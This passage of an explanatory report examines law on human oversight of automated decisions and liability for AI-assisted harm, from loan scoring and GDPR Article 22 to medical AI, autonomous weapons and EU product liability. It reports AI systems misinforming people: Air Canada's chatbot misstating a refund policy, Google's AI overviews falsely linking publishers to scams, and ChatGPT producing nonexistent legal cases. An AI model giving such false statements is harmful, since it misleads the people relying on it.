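| SCHUFA: is the score itself the decision? | Yes | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on it | Depends on how often it changes her mind |
| UK: meaningful human involvement? | No | Doubtful | Probably |
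| California: human involvement? | No | Doubtful | Yes, if she can interpret the score |
| Formal class | Trivial monitoring | Endpoint action | Endpoint action |

The first clerk fails every legal test because she cannot change the outcome. Training her or giving her an hour per file would not help.

The second clerk has the authority that all the tests require, so the dispute would be about time. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she gets through 120 words before the deadline, and she finishes her forty files in twenty minutes. That may be enough time to refuse someone who reports no income, but not to compare a self-employed courier's accounts and bank statements, which is where the score is most likely to be wrong. The Californian wording is the hardest for the bank to satisfy because it expressly requires her to analyse other relevant information as well as the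 output. But none of the tests sets a minimum time, so the bank could argue that she reads quickly or that most files are simple.

The third clerk has the best claim to be making the decision, and her routine also leaves better evidence of the score's influence. If clerks initially approve 300 of 1,000 applicants with scores below the cut-off, but keep only 20 of those approvals after seeing the scores, the bank would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. If they keep 270, the score has had much less influence. With the second clerk's screen, the bank would know only how many applicants she finally approved, so it could not tell whether she agreed with the score or deferred to it.

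This record does not make the decisions correct. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who answered before seeing the model's estimate were only slightly more accurate than those who saw it immediately. The routine might therefore improve the bank's legal position more than the courier's chances of a correct decision. The bank could also undermine the routine by telling clerks that a first decision conflicting with the score will count against them.

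### Whether the formal classes expose a token reviewer

Chiodo and colleagues relate their three classes to Article 22. They read the article as generally prohibiting trivial monitoring for significant decisions, and European guidance as currently treating an endpoint action as sufficient human involvement. They want the law to go further and favour involved interaction, because each real query reveals something about what the program is doing and so breaks one large black box into smaller ones.

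The classification is good at detecting sham controls, such as an "approve" button that the software ignores, because a query is real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outcomes. Adding questions does not necessarily give the clerk a larger role or turn an endpoint action into an involved interaction. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options, although a person can manage the questions more easily.

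The definitions do not distinguish the second clerk from the third. The third clerk can change her first decision after seeing the score, so both final outcomes are still possible whichever answer she gives first. Only her final answer is therefore a real query, which puts her in the same class as the clerk with 30 seconds. The order of reading and scoring makes no difference on its own, but the bank could change her classification by, for example, letting a first approval stand unless a second person reviews the case.

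Chiodo and colleagues' treatment of stopping also fits loans poorly. They do not count a halt as an output, which makes sense if a halt leaves everything as it was. But if a clerk abandons the courier's file, she does not get the loan for her van, whatever the machine recommended. A clerk who can only stop the process can therefore harm an applicant whom the machine would accept, but cannot help one whom it would refuse.

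Chiodo and colleagues describe SCHUFA as a case in which automation bias turned a weak endpoint action back into trivial monitoring. They argue that involved interaction could have prevented this and kept SCHUFA within Article 22. This is their own interpretation of the case. The Court treated the agency's score as the decision and did not examine how individual bank clerks worked. More exchanges between clerk and machine would have helped SCHUFA only if they had reduced the weight lenders gave the score.

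They acknowledge that a person can answer many questions superficially and that it is difficult to classify a real system. To show that no simpler class fits, an examiner has to analyse the whole process, not just a few examples. They therefore combine the classes with five sources of failure: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace requirements. Under this second list, the problem with the 30-second review is that it is an endpoint action with too little time to react. The list gives no threshold for "too little", so a regulator would still have to test whether clerks working at that speed notice wrong scores.

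## Which decisions may be handed over entirely

If a clerk with 30 seconds per file rarely notices a wrong score, the bank could let the score decide and save her salary. Whether it should do so depends on what the clerk was meant to achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that lawmakers who require a human rarely state that person's purpose, so nobody can judge whether the requirement has worked.

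### What the human is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human, and one person can fill several at once. The last column of the table gives conditions under which each role is no longer a good reason to keep a human involved.

| Role | What the human contributes | When the reason is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, allows for unusual circumstances, counteracts bias | The human is less accurate than the machine or has no time to check |
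| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | The human could not react in time |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the outcome | A simple rule already supplies the reason |
| Dignitary | Treats the affected person as more than a data record | The decision concerns things, such as sewer maintenance |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | The human has no power over it |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has done something about the risks | The human fills no other role |
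| Friction | Slows the system down | Speed does no harm |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | Keeping it makes decisions worse for others |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | They can use it without help |

These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains the result must understand how the machine reached it, but need not be able to change it. A "liability sponge", who takes the legal blame, only has to be present. If a bank calls its clerk a safeguard against errors but gives her only a "confirm" button, she cannot correct errors, and the bank has made her a liability sponge.

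The stated purpose of keeping a human involved can also hide another one. Professionals who want to keep their jobs, including lawyers and legal academics according to Crootof and colleagues, can easily argue that they are needed to catch mistakes. If the real aim is accuracy, a better algorithm might achieve it without the errors that a human adds.

Lawmakers also can't choose which decisions to hand over by listing what people and machines each do well. Engineers have drawn up such lists since 1951, when one list rated machines better at routine work and people better at improvisation. Crootof and colleagues call relying on these lists a trap, because combining a person with a machine creates a new system with its own problems. In the pooled experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which supports their argument.

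Legal incentives sometimes determine whether a human takes part in a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a bank a reason to add a human reviewer. The US National Security Agency, by contrast, reportedly minimized human review of surveillance material, reasoning that sorting by machine alone would not count as a "search" under the Constitution.

### Five criteria for full delegation

Many public-law rules distinguish decisions that follow a fixed rule from those that need discretion. Registering a car mostly means checking that the right documents exist, whereas approving a new road means weighing noise against travel time. But a fixed rule can depend on a disputed fact. A rule that stops benefits above a certain income is easy to program, but someone still has to establish what a casual worker earned in a given fortnight, which is the kind of question Australia's Robodebt scheme got wrong.

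Reversibility depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. If a council wrongly refuses a parking permit, it can issue one later and refund the fines. A bank can also approve the courier's loan after first refusing it, but if she lost her delivery contract in the meantime, the late approval will not bring it back.

The more serious the possible mistakes, the more harm a more accurate machine prevents. Suppose an AI system misses 2 tumours in every 100 and radiologists miss 5. Leaving the decision to radiologists would then mean 3 more undetected tumours per 100. The same argument supports driverless cars if they crash less often than people do. Most people would still sooner let a machine choose an acne cream than a chemotherapy dose, and severity does justify demanding better evidence about both the machine and the human it would replace.

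The number of people affected matters because a machine repeats its mistakes. If 200 loan officers each have their own prejudices, an applicant refused by one may succeed with another, but if the whole bank uses the same score, every branch will refuse her. However, an analyst can find a repeated error more easily than 200 separate ones, and the bank can fix it for everybody at once.

Delegating a decision can be more acceptable if an appeal can correct it, but appeals can also add errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq imagines wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a model grades 1,000 students and marks 50 too low. Ten of the 50 appeal, and eight succeed. Another 100 students with correct grades appeal, and 12 get a higher grade. The number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 54. Appeals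 help only if wronged people find out about the error, complain and reach a reviewer who can tell good complaints from bad ones.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that did badly on all five criteria. As Crootof and colleagues describe it, MiDAS flagged people for suspected fraud and sent them automated questionnaires, often to online mailboxes they did not check. If they did not reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement.

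A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong. Findings that involved a human reviewer were still wrong 44 per cent of the time. The gap suggests that review helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

Fraud normally requires intent, and a mismatch between two records cannot establish intent. The penalties were severe, and a refund years later does not undo a missed rent payment. MiDAS applied the same faulty procedure to everyone it flagged. People could in theory respond to a questionnaire, but many never saw it, and MiDAS treated a missing reply much like an admission of fraud.

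After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination. If those reviewers did no better than the earlier ones, 44 of every 100 accusations would still be false. The agency could have prevented more of the harm by letting the system flag cases for investigation but never accuse anyone, and by requiring evidence that the person had received the questionnaire.

### Public authorities in Germany, France and Austria

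Germany limits full automation by the type of decision. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets a machine issue an administrative decision alone only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", meaning a final say over how a vague legal term applies. The section read this way in April 2026, the month before a Bundestag committee reported on a bill to amend the Act.

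Authorities have made little use of the section. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a chapter in the Italian Journal of Public Law, names broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration as the few practical examples. The section's limits are also less clear than they look. If the law gives an authority a choice but the facts leave only one lawful option, automation may be allowed. Courts can fully review how an authority applies a term such as "prevailing public interest", so the term may leave no discretion in the legal sense, but it may still be too complex for an algorithm.

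If an authority automates a decision without the required legal basis, the decision is unlawful but usually remains valid until someone challenges it. Courts may disregard the breach as a procedural error. If the decision needed discretion that no human exercised, it may be void from the start.

Under German tax law, whether a decision may be fully automated depends on the individual case rather than the type of decision. The tax office can assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. A return goes to an official if risk-management software flags it, it is picked for a random check, or the taxpayer requests this in a special field on the form. That field addresses a common weakness of automated decisions, that the affected person may know something the program has no box for. A bank could add a similar field to its loan form at little cost, but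 someone would have to read what applicants write there.

Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions. Instead, authorities must regularly check that their algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and must offer advice and hearings with a person who is easy to contact. These safeguards protect people only if the checks find errors and the later hearings can change the result.

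France looks more closely at the algorithm. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. It relied on several safeguards:

- The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. If secrecy rules prevent this, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
- The affected person can ask the authority to reconsider, and this time it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
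- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health records.
- The authority must control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case.

The Council concluded from the last requirement that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Matthias's lifts, which keep learning from passenger traffic, would fail this test. A model with fixed weights might pass, but only if officials can explain its results, which is difficult with a large neural network. The Council's decisions bind all French public authorities. French law is stricter for courts and bans automated decision-making in judicial matters.

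Austria has required a human to approve each administrative decision. According to a draft on the Austrian Parliament's website, this rules out fully automated systems. The draft proposes a legal basis for such systems to save time and effort. By May 2026 the proposal had become a government bill, *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (Austrian Parliament, 2026).

### Refusing and prescribing medical treatment

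California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law still allows insurers to approve treatment automatically.

This division makes sense because the two errors harm different parties. A wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, so the insurer has a strong reason to look for such mistakes. A wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, and the patient may not know that it was a mistake. The rule is harder to justify for dangerous treatments, because approving an unnecessary operation can also do harm. Its value also depends on how carefully the physicians review refusals, and the law sets no minimum time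 for this.

Utah is handing over a medical decision in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

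In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the physician can only limit the damage, for example by telling the patient to stop using the cream. The weekly sample is mainly a check on the system, because no physician will ever look at most patients' cases.

A few hundred cases can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If reviewers find no harmful prescription among the first 100, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 clean cases, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. If one prescription in 1,000 were harmful and the physician checked 20 a week, he or she would see a harmful one about once a year. For errors this rare, the pilot would have to rely on reports from patients and pharmacists. That may be acceptable for a mild cream, but the same schedule would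 be far too short for a drug that can kill.

These figures also assume that the physician recognises every error despite automation bias. Utah could test this by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's suggestion.

### Weapons and nuclear launch

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks.

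This exemption exists because a person may have no time to approve each shot at an incoming rocket. Crootof and colleagues add that incoming missiles have no dignity that would require a human to make the decision. That argument holds only if the system identifies its target correctly, since it could mistake a passenger airliner for a missile. The directive allows a commander to exercise human judgement earlier, when choosing where and when to switch the system on. This could satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control if the commander understands how the weapon behaves, but the directive's word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgement is enough.

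International talks have not produced a stricter rule. In November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus, met in Geneva. During the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names both countries and adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures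 will be legally binding.

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons, where a mistaken launch would be irreversible and could kill millions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Both are political statements, and neither has a system for checking compliance.

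The word "informing" extends the 2022 commitment beyond the final order. A leader who has a few minutes to respond to a screen showing an attack formally makes the decision, but may have no way to check the warning. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved many more missiles. He could correct the system's error because he had relevant knowledge from outside it. A commitment that covered only the final order would not protect that kind of independent check.

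### The dispute over a right to a human decision

Most of these laws reserve particular decisions for humans, but some scholars defend a more general right to have a human decide. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. They also argue that automation changes the decision, because it favours what can be counted. A loan officer might ask whether the courier is reliable, whereas a model can only make a prediction from whether people with similar records repaid.

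A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what is at stake. Someone who has never felt shame, boredom or need could not fully grasp what a prison sentence or the loss of benefits means. On this view, the person who hears the case should also decide it, rather than just gather information for a machine that decides.

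Huq examines several possible grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, the chance to take part, reasons for the outcome and individual treatment. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds each inadequate. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. According to Notice & Comment, he sees no intrinsic moral objection to automated government, but accepts practical and technical limits and wants the machine's design to take account of due process and privacy.

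In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. If the score is calibrated, about 20 per cent of borrowers with a predicted 20 per cent risk of default will default. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, because a model can be calibrated without separating higher-risk borrowers from lower-risk ones. If 8 per cent of all borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a score of 8 per cent is perfectly calibrated.

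A score that is calibrated overall can also be unfair to a group. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a score of 20 per cent and 200 of them default, as predicted. If 100 of the borrowers are self-employed and only 10 of those default, the score is twice their actual default rate. Huq's right would help the courier only if the bank had to check calibration for groups like hers, and if the score also did well at separating borrowers who would repay from those who would default.

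Defenders of human decisions can reply that some decisions have no outcome to calibrate a machine against. Researchers can check whether a prisoner reoffends after release, but no later event shows whether the prisoner deserved mercy. Crootof and colleagues think that a human judge might remain central to sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. They also cite a study in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more.

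Huq's supporters can answer that a right to a human decision is only as useful as the attention the human gives the case. An official with 30 seconds per file cannot offer much understanding, and human reviewers in Michigan still approved many false accusations. Green warns that human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so it may make matters worse if people find a decision more legitimate just because a human took part. Money spent on individual hearings also mainly helps those who ask for one, while fixing the model helps everyone it is used to assess.

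Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the dignity argument, which narrows the disagreement. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute this version, but the version also gives no reason to care whether the human listens. In the weaker version, which they find more palatable, the human matters because of what they do, such as hearing facts the machine missed or letting the person contest the result. Much of this is still possible when a machine makes the first decision, as in German tax assessment, provided that people can reach an official with the time and authority to change it.

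Huq's position also doesn't require excluding humans from decisions. In 2023, Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned humans from taking part in a decision, though at least one scholar had proposed such bans for cases where people would add error and bias. A ban would stop reviewers from correcting decisions in unusual cases as well as from making mistakes, so it would need strong evidence that they do more harm than good even when they have enough time.

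Huq's approach suits lending better than sentencing, because repayment can be observed. But a bank that refuses everyone below the cut-off never learns which of them would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a small random sample of the people its model rejects and accept some losses.

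## Who is liable when an AI-assisted decision causes harm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. The system detects a small shadow on a patient's X-ray, but the radiologist's screen shows a green banner that reads "no urgent findings". The note about the shadow is in a side panel that the radiologist has to click to open. The radiologist has a long list of X-rays to read, leaves the panel closed and reports this one as normal. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds the tumour, which has spread.

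The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital (the deployer) and the software firm (the provider). Each claim needs different proof, and the same interface can help one defendant's case and hurt another's. The details vary between countries, but the main claims work roughly as follows.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | What the interface can show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the radiologist | Care below the professional standard, which caused the harm | Whether she could see the note, and how long she had the scan open |
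| Hospital's liability for its staff | Negligence by an employee in the course of the job | The same facts |
| Hospital's own negligence | Unreasonable procedures, which caused the harm | Caseload, settings, training and earlier complaints about the panel |
| Provider's product liability | A defect, which caused the harm | Where the note appeared, how test users coped and whether a safer layout was feasible |

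### Negligence by the radiologist

The radiologist owes the patient reasonable care, so the dispute would be about whether she fell short of it and whether that caused the harm. If the log records that she opened the panel and dismissed the note after two seconds, her defence is weak. If she never opened the panel, the log is harder to interpret, because she may have been careless or may have reasonably taken the green banner to mean that the AI had found nothing. Mock-juror studies suggest that people judge a radiologist more harshly when the AI found what she missed, but a court would also ask whether a careful colleague would have seen the shadow without the AI.

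Even a claimant with strong evidence that an interface was badly designed can lose if they cannot prove that the design caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent. A majority of Britain's highest court refused compensation because the patient would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Some other legal systems compensate for a lost chance.

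American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge, to decide whether a precaution was reasonable. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. Suppose a second reading of each scan costs €4 and a missed tumour causes €300,000 of harm on average. Skipping second readings is negligent if they prevent one such harm in 30,000 scans, because each reading then saves €10 on average, but not if they prevent one in 100,000, because each then saves only €3. The answer therefore depends on how much the precaution lowers the risk, which is often the hardest number to find.

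In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that the formula breaks down when an AI system detects patterns no human can see. Verifying such a result would demand more than a doctor's senses allow, so *B* is effectively infinite and she is arguably not negligent. This holds for checking the image by eye, but a doctor can often order a follow-up scan or a biopsy, which have ordinary, finite costs.

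### The hospital's liability for staff and procedures

In many countries, an employer is vicariously liable when its employees negligently harm people at work, which means it has to compensate them even if it did nothing wrong. The patient therefore doesn't have to show that the hospital's procedures were faulty, but does have to show that the radiologist was at fault. If the misleading banner excuses her, the claim against the hospital fails too. It can also fail if she is an independent contractor, as many American radiologists are.

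The patient can instead claim that the hospital was negligent in choosing the software, setting it up or organising the work around it. The facts that excuse the radiologist help the patient make this claim. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a European Commission forum, describes a hypothetical radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings per shift. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, she would have about 29 seconds for each. The post argues that her signature carries legal liability even though nobody has done the thinking it stands for. A court could reasonably blame the people who drew up such a schedule.

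Htin argues that deployers should be considered negligent if they put a human in the loop without designing the work around what people can do. For example, a hospital would have to train staff on the system's failures, and a court using risk scores might have judges enter their reasoning before seeing the score. If a deployer skips cheap steps like these and grave harm follows, Htin says the breach will be "mathematically evident".

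That goes too far, because a precaution that is easy to take must also work. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, slowing people down only partly offset the effect of bad advice. The patient would need evidence that a different routine would probably have caught his tumour.

### The interface as a design defect or an inadequate warning

In this case the AI model worked, because it found the shadow. If the product has a defect, the defect lies in the screen.

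American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law written by judges, lawyers and scholars. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The patient's lawyer could propose a banner that reads "one finding to review". If the provider had tested both versions and found that 12 of 40 radiologists overlooked the note in the side panel but only 2 of 40 overlooked it in the banner, the results would show that the provider knew of the risk and had an inexpensive remedy.

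The provider could answer that a banner flagging every faint shadow might catch this tumour but also send hundreds of healthy people for unnecessary scans. Htin would treat a system as defective if its lack of friction makes operators complacent in high-stakes work. Under the *Restatement*'s test, the patient would still have to show that the added friction makes the product safer overall.

A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. For medical products, American manufacturers can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. A warning's adequacy therefore depends on whether it reached the radiologist in a form she could use. A sentence on page 80 of the manual is weak evidence of that if she doesn't consult the manual while reading scans.

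Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a risk by design may not rely instead on a warning, however clear, that leaves much of the risk in place. "Always open the findings panel" is such a warning, because moving the finding into the banner would make it unnecessary. A warning can be enough when no better design exists. If every available system misses some tumours behind the heart, the provider may only be able to say so plainly where radiologists will see it.

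Providers can also argue that the user misused the product, but this defense is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, and automation bias is foreseeable. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, people in a simulated fire followed a guide robot that had malfunctioned earlier. A jury may still split the blame, as a Florida jury did in 2025 between Tesla and a driver who was using Autopilot.

American claimants face obstacles before they reach these questions. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Tschider (2024) writes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that AI developers also limit their liability by contract and use human error as a defence. This defence is especially harsh when the injured person was also responsible for overseeing the AI, as with someone who relies on a health app. In a minority of states, a claimant who was even partly at fault recovers nothing.

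### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability rules, partly to deal with software. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date later corrected from 9 December (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Older products generally stay under the previous rules, so a hospital that bought its software in 2025 may face a lawsuit under the old law in 2028.

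The provider's liability does not depend on fault, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Software counts as a product however the provider supplies it, including as a cloud service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The provider can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates, as long as the software remains under the provider's control.

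The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses, so the courier could not use it to claim for a wrongly refused loan, even if the bank's scoring software were defective.

On interfaces, the directive's preamble resembles the American rule. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A court can also consider the product's design, presentation and instructions when it decides what safety people were entitled to expect.

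The patient cannot see the provider's usability tests, so the directive lets a court order the provider to disclose them once the patient has made a plausible case. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. Reed Smith notes that the court can require evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so the provider may have to compile a clear account instead of handing over raw files.

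Several presumptions then make proof easier. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The provider does not disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. Htin's description leaves out the second condition. The provider can rebut all these presumptions.

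The second item in the list gives patients a new use for interface rules. They could argue that a breach creates a presumption of defect, provided the court accepts that the rule was meant to prevent missed diagnoses. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error caused by a device's ergonomic features. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to medical devices, in August 2028, a screen that prevents effective oversight could breach that article too.

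The directive also limits the provider's ability to use the radiologist as a moral crumple zone. If a defect and someone else's mistake together caused the harm, the provider still owes the patient full compensation, but it can try to recover part of this from the hospital under national law. A provider can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. The defence looks weak for a misplaced warning, because an afternoon of testing with radiologists could have exposed the problem.

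Courts will have to settle where a product ends and information begins. In 2021, the EU Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make a printed newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A provider might argue that a mistaken "no urgent findings" result is only information. That argument seems weaker for diagnostic software, since producing such findings is the software's purpose.

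### National implementation and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each member state must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month. The law takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

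If a state is late in implementing the directive, the patient generally cannot sue a private firm on the directive alone. National courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay.

The directive deals with defective products and leaves negligence by hospitals and other deployers to national law. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

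The proposal's withdrawal matters less for the missed tumour than for delegated decisions. According to the proposal's preamble, the new rules did not need to cover harm from a human decision that merely took AI advice into account, because the injured person could trace the harm to a human act. Most decision support fits that description, including the radiologist's report.

In October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members want AI firms to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that authorities enforce, and fines paid to regulators do not compensate patients who are harmed.

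### Companies that blamed the tool or the user

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount retroactively. Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had negligently misinformed him and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

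Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes the airline as arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the phrase is the tribunal's summary of what the airline's position amounted to. The tribunal rejected that position because the chatbot was part of the website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how the argument fares than of settled law.

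Google made a more sophisticated version of the argument in Munich. In January 2026, its search engine produced AI overviews that linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The overviews appeared when someone searched for a company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began by answering "yes". The first source it listed was an article about other firms, and it did not mention the publishers.

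On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements in its AI-generated search overviews (LG München I, 2026). German courts had previously treated search engines as intermediaries that must act only once they learn of an obvious violation. The court decided that an overview is Google's own statement because it gives an answer in its own words and structure, comes from a system that only Google can influence and, in this case, made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

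Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people read without reading the article. The overview was complete in itself and carried no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its advertised benefit if users had to open every link.

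The ruling is narrower than some coverage suggests. It is an interim injunction, and German law does not require fault for an order to stop a statement. A claim for damages could raise different questions. The court also did not decide whether a provider's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had not compared the text with its sources. Google has announced an appeal and calls the errors "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*.

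The reasoning only partly applies to the hospital. Unlike a member of the public, who has no duty to check a search result, a radiologist has the job of checking the scan, so a provider can more fairly argue that she should have looked. The court's point about presentation still applies, because the green banner was complete in itself and gave her little reason to open the panel.

### When the vendor acts as the employer's agent

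Air Canada and Google had to answer for tools on their own websites, but *Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor whose customers use its software to make decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says more than a hundred employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's hiring platform. He claims its screening tools discriminate. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the employers make the decisions.

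American laws against employment discrimination also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. He had plausibly alleged that employers handed part of their traditional role, rejecting applicants, to Workday, and that its software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Under this reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates would not be an agent.

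The judge drew on evidence available to an applicant, the timing of a rejection. Mobley received one at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying, which made it plausible that no person had read his application. In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

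If courts accept the agency theory, the vendor's design choices will affect its legal position. A tool that lists applicants with the employer's own criteria beside each name looks more like a spreadsheet, while one that hides low-scoring applicants unless a recruiter changes a filter comes closer to rejecting them itself. The theory would also add the vendor as a defendant, but the employer remains liable for its own discrimination.

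### Duties that a professional cannot hand over

Sometimes a person can delegate a task but remains answerable for the result. In American federal courts, for example, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking the citations. Several of the cases did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after their opponents could not find them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

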